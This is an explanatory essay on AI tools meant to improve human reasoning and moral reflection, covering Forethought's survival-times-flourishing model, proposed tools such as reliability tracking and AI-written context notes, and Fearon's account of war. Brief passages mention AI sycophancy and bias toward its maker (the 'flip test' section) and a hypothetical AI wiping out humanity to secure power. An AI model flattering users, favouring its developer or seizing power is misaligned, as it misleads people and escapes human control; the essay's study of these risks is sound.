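# AI for better reasoning and moral reflection: does it help humanity both survive and flourish?

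## The claim and the ideas it rests on

"AI for epistemics" usually means AI tools meant to make their users' beliefs and decisions more accurate. Epistemics here means how people and institutions work out what is true and what to do. The tools include forecasting systems, fact-checkers and assistants for philosophical argument. Since 2024 a small group of researchers has argued that the world needs such tools sooner than the market would supply them. Much of this writing comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society might handle the arrival of very capable AI.

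The case is that better reasoning prevents catastrophic mistakes, and better moral reflection improves what people do with the future if they survive. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), by the researcher Lukas Finnveden, makes both arguments. Finnveden argues that hardly anyone with power wants human extinction or a takeover by AI systems, so most of the risk comes from "unforced errors", disastrous choices that people would have avoided had they understood the situation. Finnveden also argues that strong epistemic abilities would help people deliberate about morality, for instance by letting them picture what living by a principle would realistically involve.

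A society can succeed at one part and fail at the other, so evidence that AI helps with one isn't necessarily evidence that it helps with the other. A government with excellent forecasts might avoid every disaster but settle permanently on an unjust way of running things. A society that had thought hard about its values might still end up in a war because it misread a rival.

### Survival, flourishing and the two-factor model

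In the essay series *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill puts survival and flourishing on a common scale. He models the value of the future as roughly the chance that humanity survives multiplied by how good the future is if it does. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement that MacAskill wrote with Philip Trammell, gives the exact definitions.

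Surviving (S) is the probability that nothing happens by 2100 that makes a future of near-zero value almost certain, where "near-zero" means within 0.1 percentage points of no value. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future given survival, as a share of the "best feasible future", which is a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. The word "survival" is a little misleading, because if AI systems with worthless goals took permanent control and left people alive, that would count as a failure to survive. If the AI systems in control instead produced something of modest worth, the takeover would count as survival with a low F, which MacAskill and Trammell admit is unintuitive.

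The model is then

V ≈ S × F

and some algebra shows what any improvement is worth:

change in V = F × (change in S) + S × (change in F) + (change in S) × (change in F)

MacAskill and Trammell use S = 80% and F = 10% for illustration, which makes the future worth 0.08, or 8% of the best feasible one. If a reasoning tool adds one percentage point to each factor, the product rises to 0.81 × 0.11 = 0.0891, a gain of 0.0091. Better odds of survival contribute 0.001 of that gain, a better future contributes 0.008, and the interaction between them contributes the remaining 0.0001. The extra point of flourishing adds eight times as much value as the extra point of survival because it improves the future in the 80% of cases where humanity survives, whereas the extra point of survival only makes a future one tenth as good as it could have been slightly more likely.

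A tool that raised S from 80% to 81% but lowered F from 10% to 9.8% would leave the world slightly worse off, because the product of the two would fall from 0.08 to 0.0794. Some tools might do this, for example by helping governments agree quickly on safety rules that also fix today's moral views in place.

The eightfold ratio is only as reliable as the estimates of S and F, since a point of F is worth more than a point of S only when S is larger than F. Several forecasts bear on S. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* cites a 4% chance of extinction from the forecasting platform Metaculus, 1% from a survey of superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts in tournaments), and the philosopher Toby Ord's 16% for all existential catastrophes this century. Nothing comparable exists for F. The 10% comes from philosophical argument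 about how easily a good future could go wrong, and MacAskill and Trammell treat anything from 1% to 50% as reasonable. MacAskill also concedes that the argument for prioritizing F fails for readers who think catastrophe very likely.

The case for AI that improves reasoning doesn't depend on this ranking, though. If a tool raises both factors, it is worth having whichever one matters more. The ranking does affect which tools to build first.

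S and F are probably linked. Forethought offers a toy case in which the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. If someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world they saved is badly run, so its expected F is only 1.9%. MacAskill and Trammell use the case to argue that preventing a catastrophe is worth less than it looks. The case also helps explain why better reasoning appeals to people who care about both factors. On the same invented numbers, cutting only the badly run world's risk to 2% raises its value from 0.0062 to 0.0098, while turning it into a well-run world raises its value to 0.186, thirty times the original. If poor reasoning is a large part of what makes a world badly run, a tool that fixed it would do far more good than preventing a catastrophe. That condition may not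 hold, since corruption, fear and conflicting interests also make worlds badly run.

The model assumes that nearly all value lies in the distant future, that people today cannot change the odds of surviving later centuries, and that F is positive. If the expected future were worse than nothing, raising S would do harm. The model does not require a belief in objective moral facts. Someone who rejects such facts can read "a better future" as one closer to the preferences they would hold after ideal reflection.

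### Facts, wisdom and moral reflection

"Better reasoning" covers at least three different abilities. Suppose a ministry is deciding whether to hand its electricity grid over to AI agents. It might need to estimate the chance of a serious failure in the first year, which is a matter of facts and probabilities. It might need wisdom, the judgement of what matters in a decision, to notice that a plan meant to make the grid more reliable has become a way to cut costs, or that the risk assessment covers only failures engineers can reverse. It might also need moral reflection, which means asking questions whose honest answers could change the values it started with. For example, it might ask whether it owes anything to the agents themselves, or to citizens thirty years from now who could not undo the handover.

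In *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, Owen Cotton-Barratt defined wisdom roughly as thinking that is good at avoiding large-scale errors. A plan can be smart without being wise if each step follows cleverly from the one before but the whole works against its original goal. The same announcement defines philosophy as the attempt to find answers by thinking when nobody can observe them. Moral reflection is largely philosophy in this sense, with the added difficulty that the people doing it are also revising themselves.

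A tool might well improve one of these abilities without improving the others, because developers improve AI systems using some measure of success, and the measure differs between abilities. Forecasts have a ground truth, since anyone can score them against what happened. Developers can therefore test a system on thousands of past questions and keep whatever works. Wise advice is harder to score because large errors are rare, their harm appears late, and no one can observe a disaster that good advice prevented. For moral questions, there may never be an event that settles the answer.

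Human approval is the obvious substitute, but a risky one. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) asks how anyone would distinguish a conceptual clarification that really clarifies from one that only feels satisfying. People are poor judges of this in the moment, so training a system on what users find helpful could make it persuasive instead of accurate. In Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), Finnveden noted a related problem, that a person who has gone down a bad path of moral deliberation may no longer agree that it was bad.

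Finnveden was nonetheless hopeful that methods could transfer. Researchers would find out which ways of arguing lead people to the truth on questions with known answers, then use them on questions without known answers. A system that could flag arguments that persuade people equally well of true and false conclusions might be useful in ethics too. Whether methods transfer in this way is one of the main cruxes of the subject. The hope is reasonable, but nobody can check that the methods still work in ethics by comparing their results with known answers.

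The three abilities also don't correspond neatly to the two parts of the claim. Facts matter to moral reflection because some moral disagreements rest on empirical ones, and knowing which do can help people decide which intuitions to trust. Cotton-Barratt illustrates why wisdom and philosophy matter to survival by imagining an AI system that wipes out humanity to secure its own power and, on later reflection, wishes it had not.

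### Why timing matters

People have always made large decisions with imperfect understanding, but they have usually had time to notice and correct some of their errors. AI may take away that time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. An intelligence explosion is a period like this, in which AI systems speed up AI research and, through it, technological change in general.

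In its newsletter summary of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought asks readers to imagine every development they would expect by 2125 happening within ten years, and calls this likely even on conservative assumptions. The paper's argument requires only that AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, not that AI systems can improve their own software.

At ten times the usual pace, society would have two years to debate a question it would otherwise have debated for twenty. MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples include new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, races to claim resources in space, and digital beings who may deserve moral consideration. Many of the choices would be hard to reverse, and they would come in quick succession. Human deliberation, elections and treaty negotiations would not speed up by themselves.

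In *Project ideas*, Finnveden says one of the best arguments against working on such questions now is that the same AI will be there to give advice on them. He answers that nobody knows whether AI systems will become good at analysing these problems before or after they become able to cause them.

### Differential development

That answer draws on "differential technological development", which writers on existential risk proposed in the early 2000s, more than twenty years before the present debate. The idea is to slow dangerous technologies where possible, speed up protective ones, and above all try to change the order in which they arrive. These writers reasoned that people get around bans on a profitable technology, and that with some technologies a single breach could be fatal. They considered it more realistic to influence the order, for example by developing vaccines and sensors before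 new biological weapons arrive. The technologies they thought worth speeding up already included ones that would make people better informed, and they hoped that a superintelligent system might advise on policy.

AI for epistemics applies this idea within AI. In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, Finnveden contrasts AI that helps people understand and predict the world with AI that helps them build new technology. He tentatively suspects that it would be good for the first kind to advance ahead of the second, and gives reasons to think the two are separable. People building technology usually get quicker and clearer feedback from their experiments and can make more precise mathematical models. People trying to understand the world rely on messier evidence from many fields, and political bias affects their work more. He notes exceptions to all of these differences, but where they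 hold, methods that help with poor feedback should help understanding more than building.

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) estimates that people could realistically bring an important application forward by anywhere from weeks to a few years, but probably not by decades. When capabilities are changing fast, even a few months could decide whether a protective tool arrives before the danger it addresses. One objection is that work on better reasoning is just work on more capable AI. Cotton-Barratt partly accepts this, because wisdom is a capability and probably needs strong general abilities. But systems with the same general ability could still differ in how wise they are.

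### A short history of the field

Finnveden's *Project ideas* appeared in January 2024 and listed projects people could start on, such as an organisation that uses AI to investigate important questions, and laws against manipulative AI persuasion. Cotton-Barratt's essay competition, hosted by the research group AI Impacts, followed that spring with $25,000 in prizes. It drew 90 entries, according to the group's *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. Finnveden's second, more analytical piece came out in August.

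In March 2025, *AI Tools for Existential Security* went much further and suggested that around 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on speeding up helpful AI applications, including epistemic tools. That summer, the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for twelve weeks of work on prototype tools for epistemics and coordination, on the view that such tools could be decisive in averting existential risk. In a later discussion on Forethought's newsletter, the foundation said that several of the projects were continuing, some with its support.

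Forethought wrote that in 2024 the underlying models were too weak for many of the tools, but that by 2026 a number of useful ones were feasible and nobody had built them. Academic interest was growing too, though much of it concerned the dangers. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), a paper with thirty authors, examined how AI could damage humanity's collective ability to form accurate beliefs.

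The field is still small, and its theoretical case comes from a small group of closely connected writers. MacAskill cites Finnveden and thanks Cotton-Barratt for help in his pages on AI and deliberation, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected writers would be.

### What could count as evidence

Nobody can measure S or F, and no experiment will show that a chatbot raised either. Researchers can test some of the steps between a chatbot's answer and those outcomes. First, the tool has to give better answers than people would reach without it. Forecasting contests test this on questions that events later settle, and researchers use tests of judgement to try to extend the comparison to questions with no answer key. Second, users have to believe the tool when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong, which controlled experiments can examine directly. Third,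 officials and ordinary users have to act on good advice when something is at stake, which researchers can examine by studying AI in use.

History bears on a different step, from better reasoning to better decisions. Better reasoning might have stopped the people behind past disasters and moral catastrophes if they mostly lacked understanding, but it would have done little if they understood well enough and went ahead anyway. The remaining steps rest mostly on theory. One is that better decisions lead to a longer or better future, and the other is that extra work today produces tools that would not otherwise have come in time.

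## The tools proposed between 2024 and 2026

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) offers the fullest set of designs, a series of articles describing nineteen tools in five groups. The groups would help the public judge what they read, help organisations anticipate events, help individuals make decisions they will later stand by, help people negotiate, and let people check that others are keeping an agreement without anyone revealing secrets. Forethought wrote the series to encourage people to start building, and concedes that the eventual products may look quite different.

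Hardly any of the tools need a new kind of AI. Most use an existing language model in a series of steps, such as splitting a text into claims, looking up evidence for each claim and showing the result to a reader. The main difficulties are reliability, cost and getting people to use them.

### Reliability tracking

Pundits who make bold, wrong predictions rarely suffer for it, and politicians can count on voters to forget their promises. To change this, the instalment of Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) on shared knowledge proposes software that compiles a public figure's past statements, picks out and dates specific claims, and sorts them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model then compares the factual claims with primary sources, the predictions with what happened, and the promises with what the person did. Readers see a rating for each type of claim in their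 browser, with a warning for people who have poor records, and can look up how the system arrived at each rating.

Take an invented technology executive who tells an interviewer in January that her company's driverless taxis "will be everywhere in the city by the end of the year". The system records the date and classes the statement as a prediction, though it could reasonably call it a promise, since she runs the company. It then has to decide what "everywhere" means. For vague claims, Forethought suggests taking a weighted average across the plausible readings. Suppose the system gives a weight of 0.5 to "in every district", 0.3 to "in most districts" and 0.2 to "available to the public somewhere in the city". By December the taxis serve four of the city's ten districts. Only the loosest reading has come true, so the statement scores

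0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

If the scores of her 39 other predictions add up to 15.4, her rating for predictions is (15.4 + 0.2) / 40 = 0.39. If 25 of the 40 predictions were about her own products and averaged 0.2, the other 15 averaged about 0.71. A reader would learn that she overpromises about her own company but is worth listening to about the rest of the industry. Forethought hopes such a tool would reveal this kind of pattern.

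She might object that everyone understood "everywhere" loosely. If the system had given the loosest reading a weight of 0.6, the statement would have scored 0.6, but her overall rating would have risen only from 0.39 to 0.40. A dispute over one statement therefore has little effect on a long record, but a system that consistently read one party's statements generously and another's strictly could give very different ratings to equally reliable people.

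A rating like this also doesn't account for how hard the predictions are, so someone who predicts only that the sun will rise gets a perfect score. Forethought would separately track who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones. It also suggests letting users choose which sources to trust on controversial subjects. That might make the tool acceptable to more people, but it would also weaken it, because a politician who looks honest when judged against their supporters' favourite sources has little reason to change.

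Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost from cents to hundreds of dollars, which is affordable if many readers use the same result. It worries more about lawsuits, public indifference, and unreliable speakers, who would have reason to discredit the tool or set up rivals. One way to start would be to sell assessments of companies' statements to financial firms that trade on them.

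### Tracing claims and annotating pages

Even a source with a good track record can be wrong, so provenance tracing would let a reader tap on a claim in an article, a research paper or an AI system's answer and see the sources behind it. The system would break documents into single claims, follow each one back through its citations, and estimate the links the writer left out. It would then score each source, giving lower scores for conflicts of interest and circular citations among papers. The reader could view a one-screen summary or the whole tree of sources.

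Forethought sees no obvious technical barrier but worries about accumulating errors. If a model judges each link correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get all ten links in a chain right only about 60% of the time. The system is also hard to start because it is most useful once it covers a great deal of material. In *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century*, Goldhaber proposes starting with information about where documents came from and who wrote them, backed by anything from the author's reputation to a cryptographic guarantee. Goldhaber argues that AI makes this easier because people no longer have to agree on a precise format.

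Provenance tracing is meant to influence writers and AI developers as well as readers. The tool would rate an AI system's unsourced answers as weak evidence, which would give developers a reason to make their systems show where claims come from.

Rhetoric highlighting would flag text that misleads without stating a falsehood. The tool would check a page for loaded language, selective quotation, hidden assumptions and citations that don't support the sentence they follow, then underline the worst cases and explain each in one line. Writers could also run it on their own drafts. Forethought estimates the cost for someone who reads thirty pages an hour, with twenty sentences on each page. At five model calls per sentence and 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per call, an hour of reading would use 3 million tokens and cost at least a dollar, perhaps hundreds. Few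 people would pay that for ordinary reading, so the first users are more likely to be peer reviewers, journalists and legislative staff.

Context notes extend an existing system on the social network X, where volunteers write short, sourced corrections to posts they think misleading. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank study of seven months of data, explains that a note appears publicly only if enough raters with different political perspectives find it helpful. Forethought proposes similar notes for any web page. One AI system would write them and another would predict whether a broad range of readers would approve, so that a note could appear before a false claim had spread. Readers' actual reactions would then be used to check the predictions. Forethought estimates the cost at one to ten cents for a short post, which is negligible for anything with thousands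 of readers.

The design uses agreement among readers as a proxy for truth, so a note can win broad approval and still be wrong, and an accurate note that offends one side may never appear. Still, the requirement makes it harder for one political camp to use the notes to attack its opponents, and X has found many volunteers willing to work within it.

### Testing the honesty and character of AI systems

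As people get more of their information from AI systems, those systems need checking too. Forethought proposes a public set of tests and a regular ranking that journalists could report. In one method, the "flip test", a tester describes a safety failure at the company that made the AI system and asks the system how serious it was, then asks again with a rival company's name in an otherwise identical story. If the system consistently rates the failure as less serious when its own maker is responsible, it is biased. The tester can also use this method to detect sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by changing the user's apparent opinion while keeping the facts the same.

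Other tests would check whether events that a system calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and whether it uses vague wording to avoid making clear claims. A "pedantic mode" test would list every way a careful reader could interpret an answer and penalise the system for any interpretation that was false. Developers might learn to make systems pass the tests without making the systems more honest, so Forethought suggests changing the methods from time to time.

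Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, a list of proposals by MacAskill and Moorhouse, widens this to the whole character of an AI system. Some developers publish a specification of how their models should behave. MacAskill and Moorhouse want an independent organisation to compare these specifications with what the models do under realistic pressure, for instance in long conversations with real people or when many AI agents work together. It would also review the specifications themselves, considering questions such as whether a model should obey a law that nobody has enforced for a century, or when it should refuse to help with an apparent attempt to seize power that breaks no obvious rule. Publishing the findings would give developers a reason to improve both the specifications and the models.

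MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that choosing an AI system's character is like choosing the personality of the entire world's workforce, including the advisers to heads of state.

### Incentives for speakers

Forethought expects its shared-knowledge tools to help mostly by changing how public figures behave, and much less by helping individual readers. Someone who has never heard of reliability tracking still benefits if a minister leaves out a misleading statistic because journalists would catch it.

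Suppose, for example, that a misleading claim gains a politician 10 units of support, and that being exposed would lose them 50. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the expected loss is 5, so the claim is worth making. If automatic checking raises the chance to 30%, the expected loss is 15, and the politician does better by being honest. But if supporters don't much mind being misled and exposure loses the politician only 20, the expected loss at 30% is 6, and the claim is still worth making. The argument therefore depends on an audience that punishes dishonesty as well as a tool that detects it.

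Forethought answers that the punishment for lying depends on what people are used to. It compares honesty to corruption. Lies stand out where they are rare, so people investigate them and punish the liars, but one more lie is unremarkable in a society where everyone lies. Either state can sustain itself, and Forethought thinks it is unusually easy to move from one to the other while technology is changing how people communicate. This is plausible, but the tools act directly only on the chance of exposure. Speakers could also respond by becoming vaguer, which would make their statements harder to score without making them more honest.

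The focus on incentives helps with the problem that most people won't seek out tools like these. They may not need to, because platforms could build the tools in, or journalists and analysts could use them on everyone else's behalf. Forethought notes that almost nobody looks at weather satellite data, yet nearly everyone benefits from the forecasts experts make with it.

### Forecasts and scenarios on demand

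Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness describes tools whose expected customers are governments and companies. With the first, "ambient superforecasting", an official could type a vague question, such as how good British AI will be in two years. The system would turn it into several precise questions with checkable answers, perhaps including whether a British company will have one of the ten highest-scoring models on a particular test. For each question, it would look up how often similar things have happened, search for recent information and estimate a probability. It would then explain how the precise questions differ from what the official seemed to be asking, since even an excellent forecast can mislead if it answers a different question.

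Forethought hopes officials and executives will rely less on intuition and commentators. It also acknowledges that some of the most important questions are about new situations, where past frequencies help least.

Scenario planning would suit decisions where a single probability isn't enough. The user describes a situation and an action they are considering. AI systems play the main actors, and another AI system, the "game master", decides how their choices turn out. After hundreds of runs, the user gets a summary of how often each outcome occurred and which moments most affected the outcome. They can then change the plan and try again.

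Nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. Extra runs reduce the effect of chance, but they don't correct mistakes in how the game master simulates the world. If it wrongly has governments give in to economic pressure every time, every run will contain that error, and the final percentages will look just as precise. Forethought suggests testing the method on past events, using models trained only on material from before those events.

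The same instalment proposes automating "open-source intelligence", the analysis of publicly available information. A reader would click on a news story and get a page of likely motives and relevant background. MacAskill and Moorhouse would use this for subjects such as treaty compliance and broken corporate promises, but not for military weaknesses, because publicising those could make conflict more likely.

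### Personal advisers and aids to reflection

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) on personal decision-making includes an AI "chief of staff" that would discuss a decision with the user, read their email and documents, look for precedents, and work out who else has a stake in the result. It would then write a short brief with the best options and their trade-offs, and the user could ask for more detail or change an assumption. Forethought wants the user to make the final decision. It warns that language models tend to do worse the more a case depends on its particular details, and that the crucial information is often not written down.

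"Reflection scaffolding" is the sketch closest to moral reflection. A user would share journals, voice notes or a calendar with an AI coach. It would mostly listen, but would occasionally ask a question, repeat something the user had said, or push back on a claim that seemed wrong. The coach might help someone notice that they are pursuing a promotion because they think they ought to want it. It would leave the decision to the user and might suggest a small experiment and a date to talk again.

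"Guardian angels" would run in the background and warn the user just before a likely mistake. A simple version would detect an angry email and suggest waiting an hour before sending it. An assistant like this has to be right most of the time, or people will turn it off.

All three aim for decisions that the user will still endorse later, which is a better target than what feels helpful in the moment. But Forethought admits that people can wholeheartedly endorse decisions that are bad for the world, so a tool could work as intended for a ruthless user and leave everyone else worse off. Forethought also expects that some of the people who would gain the most from such a tool would be the least willing to try it, and is especially concerned about leaders in governments and AI companies.

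MacAskill and Moorhouse combine these ideas in a "better angel" chief of staff. They expect AI agents that manage people's work and lives to become widespread within a year or two anyway, and think how these agents present information and nudge users could strongly affect behaviour. They therefore want someone to build the best one and design it around what users would want on reflection.

### Automating macrostrategy and wisdom

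Macrostrategy is research on which large-scale choices matter most for humanity's long-term future. MacAskill and Moorhouse want AI systems to do much more of it, such as designing rights and institutions for digital beings or working out which new technologies will be dangerous. They propose planning now for a hundredfold increase in research output. That would mean securing access to computing power in advance, being ready to spend far more than $100 million to run the models, and persuading decision-makers to take the results seriously.

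The obstacle is that, as with moral questions generally, there is rarely an answer to train on. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to a dataset by Oesterheld and colleagues, in which thoughtful people rated conceptual arguments, and suggest paying graduate students in philosophy and similar fields to produce more ratings. They estimate that training would take dozens of times as many. Someone would also have to pick raters with good judgement.

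AI Impacts had already held an essay competition in 2024 on what such training should aim for. Rudolf Laine won the largest prize, $7,000, for essays that distinguished between solving a problem by searching through the options on the spot and solving it with what past experience has taught. A cook, for example, can work out a recipe from chemistry or use one that generations have refined. Laine argued that a lot of wisdom is of the second kind, which he called "amortised optimisation". Such knowledge is most useful when the world changes slowly, so he expected rapid AI progress to make it relatively less important, though not useless. He thought AI could help with new strategic problems by simulating them, but that it would be harder for AI to help people who were thinking about a problem in entirely the wrong terms.

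David Manley, a philosopher and one of the judges, thought Laine's distinction missed what makes a judgement wise. It doesn't distinguish people who follow an inherited practice because they understand why it works from people who copy it out of superstition.

Thane Ruthenis, who won $6,000, argued that nobody could automate philosophy or wisdom without first defining them precisely. He defined philosophy as finding new ways to divide reality into areas that people can study separately. He defined wisdom as rules of thumb that predict what will happen if someone lives by other rules of thumb. For example, "always answer an insult" is a rule of thumb for action, and knowing that people who follow it end up in endless feuds is wisdom. Two judges advised reading the essay critically, and Manley thought it had described one thing philosophers do and one thing wise people do.

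Chris Leong's $4,000 entry was more practical and compared four ways to build a wise AI adviser: imitate people whom the developer considers wise, train on human demonstrations and feedback, work from a theory of wisdom, or show decision-makers many wise principles and anecdotes in the hope that some help. Leong favoured imitation, but Linh Chi Nguyen, one of the judges, was unconvinced, and the revised version put less weight on it. Leong also argued that a "wisdom explosion", analogous to an intelligence explosion, was plausible and might be safer to pursue.

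The most direct challenge came from Oscar Delaney, a runner-up, who argued that wisdom is intuitive and hard to justify, and that people should want early advanced AI systems to give reasons that humans can check. Manley was sympathetic and preferred systems that help humans think, which needn't be wise themselves. One example would be a map of the arguments and unanswered objections in a philosophical debate. Another entrant, Maximilian Noichl, had already made a small map of this kind for the philosophy of AI. Most of Forethought's designs fit Manley's preference, but in automated macrostrategy the AI would do much of the thinking.

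### From sketches to working tools

To encourage people to build such tools, the Future of Life Foundation ran its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* from July to October 2025. It offered researchers and software builders a shared office near San Francisco and advice from experts. Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* announced small grants for builders to make a prototype in 90 days. The winning ideas included an engine for testing claims and a chatbot meant to be enjoyable without being sycophantic.

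One of the fellows, Nathan Young, helped build an AI system that writes context notes for X. Young says in *World's First AI Community Note* that the system produced the first AI-written note that the public approved. X had begun to accept automated notes in July 2025, provided that human raters judged them by the same process as other notes. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

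That is good evidence that AI systems can write large numbers of notes that people with different politics find helpful. It is weaker evidence that the notes are accurate, and it doesn't show whether anyone on X has become more honest, which Forethought expects to be the larger benefit. X had also said that one of the programme's original aims was to broaden the range of voices that fight misinformation, but half of the visible notes now come from eight anonymous bots.

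Of the designs in this section, context notes were the clearest case of a tool in large-scale use by late 2026, though only on one platform and still with human raters. AI forecasting systems also worked, and early in 2026 Forethought judged them comparable to strong human forecasters. People could get a rough version of a briefing or a reflective conversation from an ordinary chatbot. Reliability tracking was at the early prototype stage, and software could detect some misleading rhetoric, but not yet in a way that fit smoothly into reading. Provenance tracing across the web, large-scale scenario planning and always-on guardian angels existed mainly as designs. Forethought was working on evaluating AI character, but the independent organisation that MacAskill and Moorhouse wanted was still a proposal, as was their hundredfold expansion of macrostrategy.

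## The argument that better-informed decisions prevent catastrophe

These tools can make catastrophe less likely only if mistakes cause a good part of the risk. Set out in steps, the argument from unforced errors runs as follows:

1. Hardly anyone with the power to cause a global catastrophe wants one.
2. Most of the risk therefore comes from people who misjudge their situation.
3. Better tools for forecasting and reasoning would reduce misjudgement.
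4. Such tools would therefore reduce the risk.

Finnveden gave a rough estimate of the second step's effect in an August 2024 piece for Forethought. He said that his own probability of an AI takeover would "more than halve" if he expected people to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the danger. (Someone's beliefs are well calibrated if the things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time.) This is one person's judgement, and it assumes that people's beliefs have already improved, which is a much bigger change than any single tool is likely to bring about.

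Finnveden strongly suspects that the powerful people who don't want extinction could stop the few who do. Stopping them would be harder if small groups could make the necessary weapons cheaply. Qureshi, in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, also guesses that truly malicious actors are uncommon. According to Qureshi, most harmful decisions happen because people misunderstand a situation, don't foresee the consequences, or fail to find a solution that is better for everyone. But people can fail to find such a solution even when they all fully understand the situation.

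The second step doesn't follow from the first, because people who don't want a catastrophe may still knowingly accept some risk of one. For example, the head of an AI company might correctly believe that a new system has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and a 98% chance of making the company enormously rich, and go ahead because other people would bear nearly all of the harm. A better forecast wouldn't change that decision, though it might persuade a regulator to block the system.

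Finnveden thinks people make honest mistakes but also err because they prefer some conclusions to others. When the evidence is unclear, they can believe what suits them and still think of themselves as truth-seekers. He expects people will often accept the truth if someone puts it to them clearly enough. If so, tools that make the evidence clearer would reduce both kinds of error, but they would do little to correct people who don't care what the evidence is.

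### A simple model of the gain

A short formula shows how much each step matters:

new risk = p × (1 − e × r × a)

Here p is the risk of catastrophe without the tool, and e is the share of that risk that comes from unforced errors. The share of those errors that the tool would correct is r, and a is the chance that the people making the decision use the tool and trust it. Suppose that p = 0.10, e = 0.6, r = 0.5 and a = 0.3. Then

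new risk = 0.10 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.10 × 0.91 = 0.091

The risk falls from 10% to 9.1%. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured any of the four quantities. The table shows what happens when some of them change.

| Case | e | r | a | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 9.1% |
| Tool corrects every unforced error | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 | 8.2% |
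| Everyone uses and trusts the original tool | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 7.0% |
| Everyone uses and trusts the perfect tool | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 4.0% |
| Unforced errors cause less of the risk | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 9.7% |

Finnveden's remark belongs in the fourth row. If correcting everyone's beliefs would more than halve the risk of takeover, then e is above 0.5 for that risk, but r and a could still be small. In the original example, poor adoption limits the gain more than poor accuracy does. Even with a perfect tool, the risk is still 8.2% if people use and trust it only 30% of the time.

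A fall of 0.9 percentage points in the probability of catastrophe may still be worth a great deal. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, that reduction would save more than 70 million lives in expectation.

### Who uses the tools, and when

The variable a should be the chance that someone uses the tool in the decision that would otherwise go wrong. Suppose three of ten AI companies use it, but they are the most careful ones and would make only a tenth of the dangerous mistakes. Then a is 0.1, not 0.3, and the risk falls only to 9.7%.

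Good forecasting methods have existed for years, but most institutions have not adopted them. Finnveden guesses that the methods help, but not enough for a newcomer who has mastered them to outcompete an experienced professional, and that professions are slow to change their habits. He expects AI forecasting to spread more easily because developers already score AI systems numerically, and because AI will eventually outperform human experts by enough to give institutions a strong reason to switch.

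AI reasoning tools may be adopted too late for the decisions that matter most. Qureshi notes that researchers had proved the technology behind the mRNA vaccines by the mid-2000s, but the Covid-19 vaccines using it arrived only in late 2020. To shorten the delay, Finnveden wants researchers to demonstrate these tools early to governments and leading AI companies. He also suggests that people may be more willing to support a new method before they learn that it contradicts them. For example, a minister who has promised to publish a system's forecasts before seeing any of them will find it harder to withhold an unwelcome one.

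Availability is only part of the problem. *AI for epistemics the good the bad and the ugly* suggests that most of the task may be to motivate more people to try to understand things accurately. For example, a more accurate tool won't help if an official has already made a decision and wants a report that supports it.

### Disasters among well-informed people

The most important challenge to the second premise comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when war damages both sides and they could reach the same settlement without it. He imagined two players dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each player $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. Each player can expect an average of 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 from war, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

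More generally, suppose state A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost the two states c_A and c_B, measured as shares of what they are fighting over. If neither state likes gambling for its own sake, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B to war. To explain war between rational states, we therefore have to show why they can't reach a settlement in this range. Fearon found two convincing explanations.

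One is that states have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. If both players in the $100 game are certain of victory, each thinks war is worth $80, and no split can satisfy them both. They could correct the mistake by comparing what they know, but each would gain by exaggerating its strength, so neither can believe the other. Proving its strength can also put a state at risk. Fearon argues that Japan could not have shown Russia its real strength before their 1904 war without endangering its military plans. Better forecasting might help, because an outside analyst could estimate both sides' strength without relying on what they say.

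The other explanation is a commitment problem, which can cause a war even when both sides know everything relevant. Suppose state B has a 70% chance of beating state A this year, but only a 20% chance from next year on because A is growing stronger. Control of everything in dispute is worth 1 unit a year, and each year counts for 10% less than the one before, so permanent control is worth 10 units. War costs each side 1 unit. If B attacks now, it can expect

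0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6

If B waits, A can offer at most everything this year, which is worth 1 unit. From next year, A needs to offer only enough to stop B from fighting, which is 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 unit in total, or 0.9 in today's terms. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.9 units to B, so B attacks.

Both states would prefer a permanent deal that gave B 7 units and A 3, since war would give B only 6 and A only 2. But once A is stronger, it will have reason to demand more, and nobody can hold it to its promise. As Fearon explains, B fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it expects no attack.

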